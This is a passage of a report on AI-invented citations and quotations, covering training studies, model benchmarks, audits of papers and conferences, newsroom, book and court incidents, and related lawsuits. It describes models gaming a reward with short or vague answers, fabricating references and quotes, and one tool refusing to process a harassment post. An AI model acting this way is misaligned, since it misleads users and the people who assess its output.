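The loss of accuracy looks larger for other models and comparisons. When Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory, TruthRL reduced its share of right answers from 22.7% to 18.6%. The right-or-wrong reward raised it to 28.6%, so a developer who chose TruthRL would give up 10 percentage points of accuracy. If customers compare models by accuracy alone, developers have a strong incentive to choose the right-or-wrong reward.

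Chen and colleagues also found that the details of training affected how much answer quality fell. When the penalty for moving too far from the original model's behaviour was too weak, the model earned its reward by giving short, uninformative answers. A different reward, based on the share of supported claims, encouraged vague statements and irrelevant facts, and the AlpacaEval score fell to 42.2.

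These experiments used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and most of the questions had short factual answers. Larger models can answer more questions correctly, so they should need to decline fewer. There is reason to set a higher threshold for giving a source than for stating an ordinary fact. Someone who receives an invented reference may spend a long time looking for it, and it may also harm the person it names. If the model declines, the user can often find a real source with a search engine.

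A higher confidence threshold could make a model withhold mostly obscure references, because models recall frequently cited papers best. Its reading lists would contain fewer invented references but a larger share of well-known authors. Developers could reduce this effect by having the model search a database before it withholds a reference.

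## Invented references in tests of models and in published science, 2026

Researchers count invented references in two main ways. Some ask models for references and look up every one. This shows how often models invent references, but not how many of the invented ones an author would notice and delete. Others check the reference lists of published papers, which shows how many invented references reach readers but seldom which model produced them.

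### Ten models and 69,557 references

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models on 101 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. Naser left out the largest commercial models and tested the others without web search. The ten models gave 69,557 references. Software searched three databases for each reference and scored the closest match out of 100, with up to 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year. Naser counted a reference as real if its closest match scored at least 80.

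By this standard, about 42% of the references were invented. The rate was lowest in AI (26.6%) and highest in structural engineering (50.1%). Structural engineers publish mainly in subscription journals, so their work probably appears less in training text.

The pass mark of 80 is strict because the software compares titles by the words they share. If a real title has ten different words and a model leaves out the five-word subtitle, the reference gets 30 points for the title instead of 60. With the right authors and year, it scores 70 in total and counts as invented. Naser also published the rates for a pass mark of 65.

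| Model | Invented, pass mark 80 | Invented, pass mark 65 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 28.9% | 14.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.2% | 23.8% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 48.3% | 18.1% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |

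The choice of pass mark changes the ranking as well as the rates. Kimi K2.5 falls from sixth place to last, and GPT-5-nano from second to fifth. Under both marks, GPT-5-mini invented fewer references than the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented more than Haiku 3.5, so a newer model isn't always an improvement.

### Correcting the raw rate

Naser checked the scores by taking 75 references from each of three score bands and having GPT-4.1-mini search the web for them. In the lowest band, 8 of the 75 turned out to be real. The table applies each band's result to all the references in that band.

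| Score | References | Real in the sample | Estimated inventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 or more | 40,529 | 75 of 75 | 0 |
| 65 to 79 | 16,939 | 71 of 75 | about 900 |
| Below 65 | 12,089 | 8 of 75 | about 10,800 |
| All | 69,557 | | about 11,700 (17%) |

The corrected rate of 17% is less than half the raw 42%. Most of the difference comes from the middle band, where the strict pass mark counted every reference as invented although nearly all were real. Applying only the result of 8 in 75 to the raw rate would give 37%, which is still far too high because that sample included no references from the middle band.

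With a sample of only 75, the true share of real works in the lowest band could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 20%, which would put the overall rate between about 15% and 18%. The sample also can't be used to correct each model's rate separately. A model checked the sample and may have made mistakes.

### Requests for recent work

Naser worded some of the requests in two ways. At the strict pass mark, 74.1% of the references were invented in response to requests for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025, compared with 55.0% for requests for the most important and influential papers.

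Both figures exceed the overall 42% because they cover only prompts that required models to answer from memory. Naser's other prompts supplied a list of candidate papers and told the model to choose five. The overall figure seems to include those choices, nearly all of which should be real.

The numbers roughly fit this explanation. The prompts for answers from memory asked for at least eight papers. If Naser used equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, about 62% of the references would come from memory. If the average rate were 65% for those and zero for the papers chosen from lists, the overall rate would be 40%.

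The rates in the first table therefore understate how often these models invent references from memory, while the strict pass mark overstates it. If all the estimated 11,700 invented references came from memory, the corrected rate for references given from memory would be about 27%.

All ten models invented a larger share of references when asked for recent work, so the effect is more certain than its size. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 331,809 references from 13 models. The invented share rose from 27.6% of references dated 2000 to 98.8% of those dated 2025, which is consistent with the scarcity of recent papers in training text.

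In that test, DeepSeek V3.1 had the lowest overall rate of invented references (14.2%) and Tencent's Hunyuan the highest (94.9%). The researchers checked by hand 400 references that had been classified as invented and found only eight errors, so the raw rates need little correction.

### Prompts that did not ask for references

A third kind of prompt told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 answers contained a reference. This shows mainly that the models followed the instruction, though Naser concludes from it that models invent references only because people ask for them. Naboulsi used a fairer control, prompts that didn't mention sources, and post-trained models still invented citations in many of their answers.

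### Agreement and repetition

Naser found two ways to filter out many invented references without looking anything up. The first is to ask several models and keep the references on which they agree. Of the titles given by just one model, 16.5% matched a real work, compared with 87.4% of those given by two models and 95.6% of those given by three or more. The second is to ask one model the same question three times and keep the references that recur. Of the references that appeared once, 28.6% matched a real work, compared with 88.9% of those that appeared at least twice.

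Both filters rely on the fact that invented references tend to vary from one answer to the next, which Agrawal and colleagues had used in their indirect questions. But if Naser's figures include papers chosen from supplied lists, the reported gains are probably too large, because models that choose from the same list of real papers will often agree on one.

Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, provide figures that avoid this problem. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, authors and abstract of each of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references per paper. They did this once at low reasoning effort and once at high effort, which lets the model work on the answer for longer. The two lists for a paper shared about seven references on average.

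Their counts imply that about 89% of the shared references matched a database record, compared with 72% of the others on the low-effort lists. Repetition therefore helps identify references that match, but less than in Naser's test. Keeping only the shared references would also discard more than half of those that matched.

The references that pass such filters also tend to be heavily cited. In Naser's test, the real papers that each model cited had a median of 359 to 1,133 citations, while the median paper in these fields has 50 to 100. A database search is a better way to find an obscure but relevant paper.

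### GPT-5.5 and other newer models

Mobini and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without web search. They required a close match to the title, at least partial agreement on the authors and the right surname for the first author.

| References from GPT-5.5 | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | 78.3% | 84.8% |
| Possible match | 9.4% | 8.5% |
| No match | 12.4% | 6.8% |

Higher effort improved the results in every field the researchers report. The last row is the best guide to how often references were invented, but its figures are probably too high because, as the researchers point out, a failed search doesn't prove that a work doesn't exist.

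*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* reports a harder test, in which researchers removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it, with an identifier. In 50 of the passages, the removed reference was itself invented, so there may have been no obvious real paper to name. Across all the models, 55.4% of responses were invented references.

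Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate, inventing a reference in 10.2% of requests, but it declined to answer 52.1% of the time. Of the references it did give, 21.3% were invented, which is the relevant figure for someone who already has a reference from it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely declined and invented 13.0%.

### Excess unmatched references

A test with fixed prompts can't show how many invented references people publish. To estimate this, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three archives of preprints, which authors post before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. The researchers reduced the references to a small unmatched group in four steps:

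1. Software looked up each title in two large databases and matched 95.1%.
2. GPT-4o-mini removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33% unmatched.
3. Software extracted the remaining titles again, in case it had misread them, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. The researchers searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some real works still went unmatched, for example because the databases didn't cover them. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022, before people could have used ChatGPT widely, and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treat the earlier share as a baseline for ordinary errors and count only the excess as invented.

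Suppose that 1.0% of references went unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% do now. Among 100,000 new references, 1,400 would be unmatched. Ordinary errors would account for about 1,000 of these, leaving an estimated 400 inventions, but the count would not show which 400 were invented. Any one unmatched reference would have only a 29% chance of being invented, so a journal that punished authors for every unmatched reference would usually be punishing them for ordinary errors.

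The table gives the estimates for August 2025, the last month of data.

| Archive | Main subjects | Invented share | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computer science | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives for the whole of 2025. The figure is partly a projection that assumes the trends continued from September to December. PubMed Central accounts for nearly two thirds of the August total, but the researchers examined only a tenth of its recent papers, so each excess reference they found there seems to represent about ten in the full archive.

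The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their old level, but they might have risen, for example if authors began citing more material that databases don't cover. However, other evidence also points to language models. Invented references were more common in arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing (correlation 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI search and research tools, which add citations automatically, may explain the delay.

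The estimate could also be too low. In the last step, a title counted as real if several papers had cited it, even if Google Scholar had no record of the work itself. An invented title that several authors had copied could therefore be counted as real.

### Who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues also asked whether the names in invented references belong to real researchers. They matched names from arXiv papers to author profiles, and accepted a match only if the researcher's work was close in subject to the citing paper. They couldn't tell which individual references were invented, so they weighted each unmatched reference by its probability of being invented.

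Names in invented references were 22.2% less likely to match a real author than names in comparable real references. When they did match, the authors had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors in real references from the same month and field. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to have male names.

This fits the evidence that models are more likely to answer when a name is familiar. A researcher gains little from credit for an invented paper, but a related bias may matter more. In papers with invented references, even the real references favoured prominent authors more than those in similar papers did. Zhao and colleagues suspect that models recommended many of these real references. If so, AI tools could direct credit to well-known researchers through accurate references as well as invented ones.

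Researchers who cite invented works tend to be less established. On arXiv, last-named authors on papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of invented references. Newer researchers know less of the literature, so they may be less likely to notice that a cited paper doesn't exist.

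### Moderation and journals

arXiv's moderators reject some submissions, though they don't systematically check references. By August 2025 the estimated rate of invention was 2.2% in rejected manuscripts, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Far more manuscripts are accepted than rejected, however, and Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got through.

They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with the versions journals later published, and 85.3% of those references were still there. This figure may slightly overstate how often journals miss invented references, because some unmatched references are real works that an editor has no reason to remove. Invented references also appeared in high-impact journals. The most influential tenth of journals had markedly lower rates and the least influential tenth had higher ones, with no steady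 trend in between.

In a separate audit, Maxim Topaz's group at Columbia University, which also ran the test of 26 models, examined PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The group found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers, according to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). Retraction Watch reports in *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) that the share of papers affected rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

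Both audits found that the problem grew quickly, but their figures for its size differ greatly. Topaz's group found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million, a total reported in CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*. That is about one in 24,000. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references in PubMed Central in August 2025 alone.

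Topaz's group probably counted too few invented references, and Zhao and colleagues too many. Topaz's group describes the references it flagged as plausible but non-existent works whose identifiers lead to unrelated papers, so it may have missed invented references with no identifier. Zhao and colleagues' excess includes inventions that nobody could confirm one by one, but it may also include real works missing from the databases. The true number probably lies between the two.

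Publishers have corrected few of the papers. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of those his group flagged remained unchanged.

### Audits of conference papers

Several teams have checked computer science conferences, using software to flag suspicious references and people to confirm them.

- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing.
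- Xu and colleagues' *GhostCite* also covers 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences.
- Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared four supercomputing conferences before and after ChatGPT's release.
- Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Our Foundations*, studied research on computing education, including the field's main annual symposium.

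| Audit | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues | 0.28% of papers (2024) | 2.59% of papers (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.89% of papers (2020–2024) | 1.61% of papers (2025) |
| Bienz and colleagues | No papers (2021) | 3.7% of papers (2025) |
| Denny and colleagues, symposium only | 3 references (2025) | 17 references, in 2.3% of papers (2026) |

All four found an increase, but they defined a faulty reference differently. Xu and colleagues included some real papers with badly wrong titles, which partly explains why their earlier rate is well above zero. Bienz and colleagues included rephrased titles. Sakai and colleagues checked only references that mentioned arXiv or the field's own conferences, so their count is a minimum.

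Of the 2,530 references that Xu and colleagues' software flagged, only 739 proved faulty when checked by hand. The rest were 1,301 real papers and 490 websites or other non-academic sources. In Sakai and colleagues' audit, 5.5% of papers with one flagged reference contained an invented reference, compared with 77% of papers with four or more flagged references.

An audit without this step can be badly wrong. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the references in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. In November he withdrew the figure in a new version of the paper, *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026), which puts the rate at 0.14%, or 13 of 9,012 references. His original software had read the references from PDF files, losing spaces and attaching stray text to identifiers. None of the references it had flagged as non-existent turned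 out to be invented. It had also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 invented references.

A baseline like Zhao and colleagues' would have exposed much of this error, because software that misreads PDF files would also have reported a high rate for papers written before ChatGPT existed.

### Rates per reference, per paper and per request

These rates can't be compared directly because they measure different things. Suppose that 1,000 papers have 40 references each and 0.39% of all the references, or 156, are invented. If no paper has more than one invented reference, 15.6% of the papers are affected. If the invented references come in groups of ten, only about 1.6% of the papers are affected, even though the rate per reference is the same.

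Invented references in published papers seem to occur both in small numbers and in clusters. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase in unmatched references came from papers where they made up a small proportion of the references. In İlter's much smaller sample, two papers contained 11 of the 13 invented references.

The rate per request depends on how many references someone asks for. If a model invents 10% of its references independently, a request for one reference has a 10% chance of producing an invented one, and a request for 20 has an 88% chance of producing at least one. Models also differ in how many references they give in response to the same prompts. In Naser's tests, GPT-5-mini's strict rate was a fifth of Claude Haiku 4.5's, and it gave about half as many references, so it produced 406 unmatched references compared with Claude Haiku 4.5's 3,885.

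No one can predict the rate of invented references in published papers from a model's rate in a test, because authors find many references without a model and may check or delete some of those it suggests. The number of invented references in published papers could rise even as a model improves, because more people use it to write papers.

### Real titles with the wrong authors

Most of the large audits search by title, so they can miss a real paper credited to the wrong people. Zhao and colleagues count only titles that don't exist. Naser's score includes authors, but a reference with the exact title, the right year and entirely false authors would still get 80 points and pass.

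Models often cite a real paper but list the wrong authors. In the test of 26 models, 7,581 references named a real paper and gave an identifier that led to it. The journal was right in 97.1% of these, but the author list was right in only 51.7% of those that could be checked. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified real papers about equally often (77.6% and 76.6% of responses), so checking titles alone would show little difference between them. Opus got the authors right for 78.7% of those papers and Sonnet for only 28.7%.

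The same errors appear in published papers. Denny and colleagues found a reference to "Conversing with Copilot", a real paper from 2023, that credited three people who had not written it. One of the names appeared to be a garbled version of a well-known researcher's. In papers from the four supercomputing conferences, Bienz and colleagues found 46 references in which most of the listed authors were wrong. That number includes references to wholly invented works, so it can't simply be added to the other counts.

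Checking identifiers doesn't catch every invented reference, because two of those İlter found carried the correct arXiv number of the paper they distorted. One of these cited "Self-Refine", a real paper, under a longer title and with invented authors. An automatic comparison of authors caught only two of the nine references that mixed real and invented details. In five cases the software found no title similar enough, so it had no author list to compare.

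Author checks also produce false alarms. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's stored copy was wrong. Another 225 had real errors in the author list, but most of these were missing names, a mistake people also make without AI.

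## Invented quotations in newsrooms, books and courts, 2025 to 2026

Software can check millions of references against databases of existing works, but no similar database exists for what people have said. Invented quotations are therefore usually discovered one at a time, when the person quoted or a suspicious reader looks for the original. In some of these cases, the writers have explained how a model's words got into print.

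### Ars Technica

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer. According to Futurism's *Drawing Lines*, an AI agent had seemingly published a hit piece about him. Shambaugh had described the incident on his blog, and the Ars Technica reporter, Benj Edwards, wanted to quote his post.

Edwards later gave an account of what went wrong, which Tobitt reproduces:

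1. He tried an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to extract verbatim passages for his outline.
2. The tool refused to process the post because it described harassment, which conflicted with a content policy.
3. He pasted the post into ChatGPT to find out why.
4. He ended up with a paraphrase of Shambaugh's words in his notes and used it in his draft without checking it against the post.

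Edwards, who was ill at the time, had first asked for exact quotations, but a paraphrase ended up in his notes where he had meant to put them. Fluent wording doesn't show whether a sentence is a quotation or a paraphrase. The original was a public web page, so he could have searched it for each quotation in a few minutes.

Ars Technica hadn't contacted Shambaugh before publication. He noticed the quotations himself and wrote that they "were not written by me, never existed", as Techdirt reported. Ars Technica retracted the article in an *Editor's Note* (2026) two days after it appeared, and later dismissed Edwards.

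### Summaries that became quotations

In March 2026 the Dutch newspaper NRC revealed that its former editor-in-chief, Peter Vandermeersch, had published invented quotations in his Substack newsletter about journalism. Vandermeersch had also been chief executive of Mediahuis Ireland, part of the group that owns NRC. The journalist Menno van den Bos found quotations he couldn't verify in 15 of 53 posts.

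Vandermeersch explained that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini to summarise reports and then written from the summaries. He wrote that he had put words into people's mouths when he should have presented them as paraphrases. He also admitted noticing AI-generated quotations in two articles late in 2025 and not correcting them.

One of the people Vandermeersch misquoted, a co-host of the podcast Journalism 2050, rejected the word "paraphrase" in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026). Vandermeersch had written about a CJR issue on the future of journalism and quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists, none of whom appeared in it. The co-host searched for the source of a remark about "immersive knowledge". Google's AI summary pointed to a speech by someone else, which quoted the co-host on a different subject. There was no original remark for Vandermeersch to paraphrase.

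The objection is convincing for these eight quotations. It may not apply to everything in the 15 posts, because Vandermeersch also summarised a real interview with the editor of The New York Times, and the summary could have contained genuine paraphrases. The distinction matters to the people quoted because they can recognise their own views when a writer rewords them, whereas the co-host had to search for an opinion that there was no record of.

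At Berlingske, an AI tool invented experts when it was asked to summarise the expert quotes in an article it had never received. It should have reported that the text was missing. The newspaper suspended the journalist responsible and corrected two more quotes elsewhere in its story. Its rules already allowed AI for research and summaries but not for writing articles, and required a journalist to process whatever a tool returned.

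The Times's false Poilievre quotation also began as a summary. In each case, someone treated a model's description of a source as the source itself.

### A book about truth

Steven Rosenbaum's *The Future of Truth*, a book about how AI reshapes reality, came out on 12 May 2026. Five days later, a New York Times reporter asked him for the source of a quotation credited to an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the American military research agency. The Times soon reported more than half a dozen AI-generated or misattributed quotations in the sections it had reviewed, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1504*. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) puts the full number of quotations that failed checking at 26.

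The book had more than 400 citations and had been through five rounds of editing, with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and had disclosed this in the acknowledgements. He writes that the early inventions were easy to catch because they came with dead links, false DOIs or no source. He believes that the AI "fixed" some quotations during the later editing, and that the ones that read cleanly survived.

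A real quotation could plausibly be altered when an author asks a model to improve a chapter. The model receives the quotations as part of the text and may polish them along with everything else. An editor reading for sense and style has no reason to question a well-phrased remark, so only someone who checks the source will notice the change.

But polishing probably doesn't explain all 26. Rosenbaum writes that the journalist Kara Swisher never said the words he had credited to her, which suggests they were invented at the research or summary stage. He has since quoted her correctly in a new edition and confirmed the wording with her by text message.

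Rosenbaum's article also contains a questionable credit. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed the answer as a quotation from "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The quotation may match ChatGPT's answer exactly, but that answer isn't a statement by OpenAI.

### Invented books and staff

A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, used an AI agent to help create the summer reading list that ran in the Chicago Sun-Times and the Philadelphia Inquirer. He made it for King Features, a Hearst company that supplies ready-made content to newspapers. The Sun-Times published the list without any review by its editors and without telling readers that another company had produced it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, noted in a post about phony quotes that 10 of the 15 recommendations were false or wholly invented.

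The list got into print because nobody looked up the titles in a library catalogue. Each company may have assumed the one before it had checked.

In June 2026, EFF employee Josh Richman wrote on Techdirt that the site News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF experts within two months. One of them, "Javier Morales", appeared in a story about an Alabama family whose son was missing in Japan. Richman doesn't establish whether a model invented the names unprompted or somebody asked for them.

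### Quotations in court filings

Lawyers have made the same mistakes as journalists, sometimes after a warning. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose law clerk found fabricated quotations in the first draft of a brief. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that did not appear in the cited rulings or misrepresented them. In May 2026 he fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

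Removing the quotation marks from an invented quotation leaves the false claim in place. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, discusses *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware case in which a lawyer deleted the marks around invented quotations but kept the false legal claims, which turned the quotations into unsupported citations. Vandermeersch's proposed alternative, presenting the invented quotations as paraphrases, would also have credited people with views they had not expressed.

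False quotations have also appeared in judges' opinions. In July 2025 Julien Xavier Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, withdrew an opinion after a lawyer pointed out that it contained fabricated quotes and misstated rulings, according to Cronkite News (2025). A false quotation in an opinion could do more harm than one in a brief, because later courts may rely on the opinion as law.

### Counting the court cases

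Damien Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. He started it in April 2025. By 23 November 2026 he had identified 2,334 cases worldwide, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

The database separates fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented rulings. A single case can include all three, so adding up the cases of each type would give more than the total number of cases. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, for example, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations.

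Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* reported in January 2026 that fabricated citations were the most common type of error, and that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent. Burton's *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases* reports that 91% of 342 US cases up to October 2025 involved invented cases or citations.

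That share may have changed since. According to *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotes or false statements of law. The database may also undercount these errors, because finding a false quotation means reading the ruling, while a search can show that a case doesn't exist.

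The number of new cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 for the fourth quarter by 23 November. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives some reason to doubt Charlotin's explanation. The researchers gave 92 legal drafting prompts to eight models that had each been the default in free ChatGPT, and checked more than 8,000 case citations. They counted a citation as hallucinated if the case didn't exist or if its name and its place in the law reports belonged to different cases. The hallucination rate fell from around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more obscure ones. But GPT-5.1 dates from late 2025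 and lawyers have had better models since, so Charlotin's explanation could still be right for 2026.

Part of the decline may also be due to a delay in finding cases. Judging by the quarterly figures, 944 of the 2,334 cases date from before 2026. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 1,630 of the cases now in the database had been decided by 17 May 2026. The database held only 1,455 on that date, so Charlotin seems to have added roughly 175 of them later. The third-quarter figure will probably rise too, though perhaps not enough to eliminate the decline.

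### Why the totals do not give a rate

A false quotation enters the database only if someone notices it, a court does more than mention it in passing, and Charlotin learns of the decision. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) says that commercial legal databases likewise include only cases in which someone was caught and the court reported it.

Counts of reported cases differ. In early June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 cases from the United States, while Lexis had put warnings on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 British cases in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

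Estimating how many filings contain false material requires knowing what share of them courts detect. Suppose court decisions identify 400 such filings in a quarter. The true total would be 800 if courts detect half of them and 8,000 if they detect one in 20. A rise in the count could mean that lawyers are making more errors or that their opponents are checking more carefully.

Turning either number into a rate would also require a denominator, such as the number of filings people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. Charlotin told Robert that, all things considered, he didn't think there were many cases. The database can't confirm his view or support the opposite claim that courts are full of invented law.

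UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research tools that use retrieval. Lawyers may correct many of those errors before filing, so these rates don't show how often errors reach court. Van den Bos's count of 15 posts out of 53 is a rate of 28%, but it covers only one writer, whose work he already suspected.

The record is even less complete outside the courts. Scientific American points out that lawyers' errors are comparatively easy to track because court proceedings are public and lawyers face sanctions for false claims. Consultancies have no similar system for exposing errors in their reports. The news aggregator Backlist lists a KPMG report promoting the business use of AI that cited hallucinated case studies, but Backlist's one-line summary is weak evidence for how they got into the report. A case study normally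 describes a particular organisation, so an invented one can credit a real company with results it never achieved.

### Rules and checks adopted afterwards

The remedies address different stages of the process, and most leave a gap.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica bans AI extraction and summary of attributed statements | Paraphrases printed as quotations | Reporters can still read AI summaries of background documents |
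| The Sun-Times requires outside content to meet its standards and carry a label | Pages that no editor at the paper reviewed | A label doesn't show whether a book exists |
| Rosenbaum corrects the book and confirms a quotation with the speaker | False quotations already in print | Copies of the first edition remain |
| Florida's Supreme Court requires filers to verify their authorities | Lawyers who don't look up cases | A filer can promise this without doing it |
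| Lexis and Westlaw add warnings and remove links | Readers who take an invented case in a ruling for a real one | A court must first spot the invention |

Ars Technica's previous policy banned unlabelled AI-generated material, but a reporter could reasonably have thought that the ban did not apply to using AI to extract someone's real words. The new rule removes that ambiguity by covering paraphrases and descriptions of a person's views as well as direct quotations. It requires reporters to take all of these from interviews, transcripts, published statements or documents they have reviewed themselves.

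The site's *AI policy* still allows approved tools to search datasets and summarise background documents if reporters verify the output. This boundary could be hard to maintain because background documents often contain statements by named people, and Vandermeersch's errors began with summaries of that kind.

Giving staff a safer tool doesn't prevent errors if they use a different one. The Danish newspaper Politiken had a tool that produced fact boxes from its own archive, but in May 2025 it printed a fact box about an author that was full of errors because somebody had used an open AI tool instead. Newsrooms could use software to compare every quoted sentence with its source before publication. This would have caught the Ars Technica error whichever tool the reporter had used, but it wouldn't work for an unrecorded telephone interview.

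Legal publishers had to deal with fake cases that courts had repeated in their rulings. When Castel attached the false *Varghese* decision to his ruling in 2023 as an example, Westlaw and Lexis at first imported its full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited. Both soon replaced the text with an image. They now put a warning above rulings that discuss invented authorities and try not to link the false citations. Occasionally, a fake case's citation has still linked to the real case at the same place in the law reports. By June 2026, only one other court had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining a lawyer.

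Automatic checking before filing could catch more errors, but it produces many false alarms. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson inserted errors into excerpts from real briefs written before 2022 and added examples of models misstating what cases decided. GPT-5, working as an agent with access to legal searches, found 84.4% of the errors. Its overall F1 score was 55.0%, which implies that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. It found 95.2% of the quotations in which the researchers replaced one or two words with synonyms, but only 52.8% of the wrong page references.

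Some failures occurred because the agent couldn't get the text or page numbers it needed. People without lawyers, who account for about 60% of Charlotin's American cases, often face the same obstacle because they can't afford commercial databases. The nonprofit Free Law Project offers free tools for checking AI output against court records, and *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) matches each tool to the kinds of error it can catch.

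## Legal claims by people and publishers falsely named as sources

People and publishers whom a model falsely names as a source can sue the company that runs it. In the United States, they have relied mainly on trademark law, which covers names that identify who produced something, and defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation.

Publishers have brought two main kinds of trademark claim under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute:

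- **Infringement** means using someone's valid trademark in commerce, without consent, in a way that is likely to confuse consumers about who produced or sponsored a product. The same test applies to *false designation of origin*, a closely related claim.
- **Dilution** applies only to names that the general American public widely recognises. The owner needn't show likely confusion, but must show that the use is likely to make the name less distinctive or harm its reputation.

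A defendant is liable for defamation only if they communicated a false statement of fact about an identifiable person or organisation to someone else and were at fault. A private person usually has to prove at least negligence. A public figure has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, a standard called *actual malice*.

### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

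Cohere is a Canadian company that sells a family of language models called Command, mainly to businesses. In 2025 fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes, The Guardian and Politico, sued it over copyright and trademarks. They alleged that Command copied or closely paraphrased their articles when retrieval was on. Their trademark claims alleged that with retrieval off, Command, when asked for a particular article, often made up the whole text and presented it under the publisher's name.

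Cohere asked the court to dismiss the trademark claims. Judge McMahon refused on 13 November 2025, in *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss* (McMahon, 2025). At this stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they could plausibly amount to a violation. McMahon therefore let the claims proceed without deciding whether Command had invented the articles. Cohere accepted that the trademarks were valid and raised three defences.

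Cohere argued that it had not used the publishers' names in commerce, because customers pay for access to the model, not for any particular answer, and only the person who asked sees the answer. McMahon's test was whether Cohere had displayed the names to consumers in connection with a commercial transaction. The publishers alleged that their names appeared in answers during a free online trial, which Cohere offered to attract paying customers, and she held that this was enough. She also accepted that readers who trust an invented article may not visit the publisher's site, so the publisher could lose subscriptions and advertising. Cohere objected that the publishers had not shown a real customer receiving such an answer, but she held that a claim can go ahead based on answers obtained by a publisher's own investigators.

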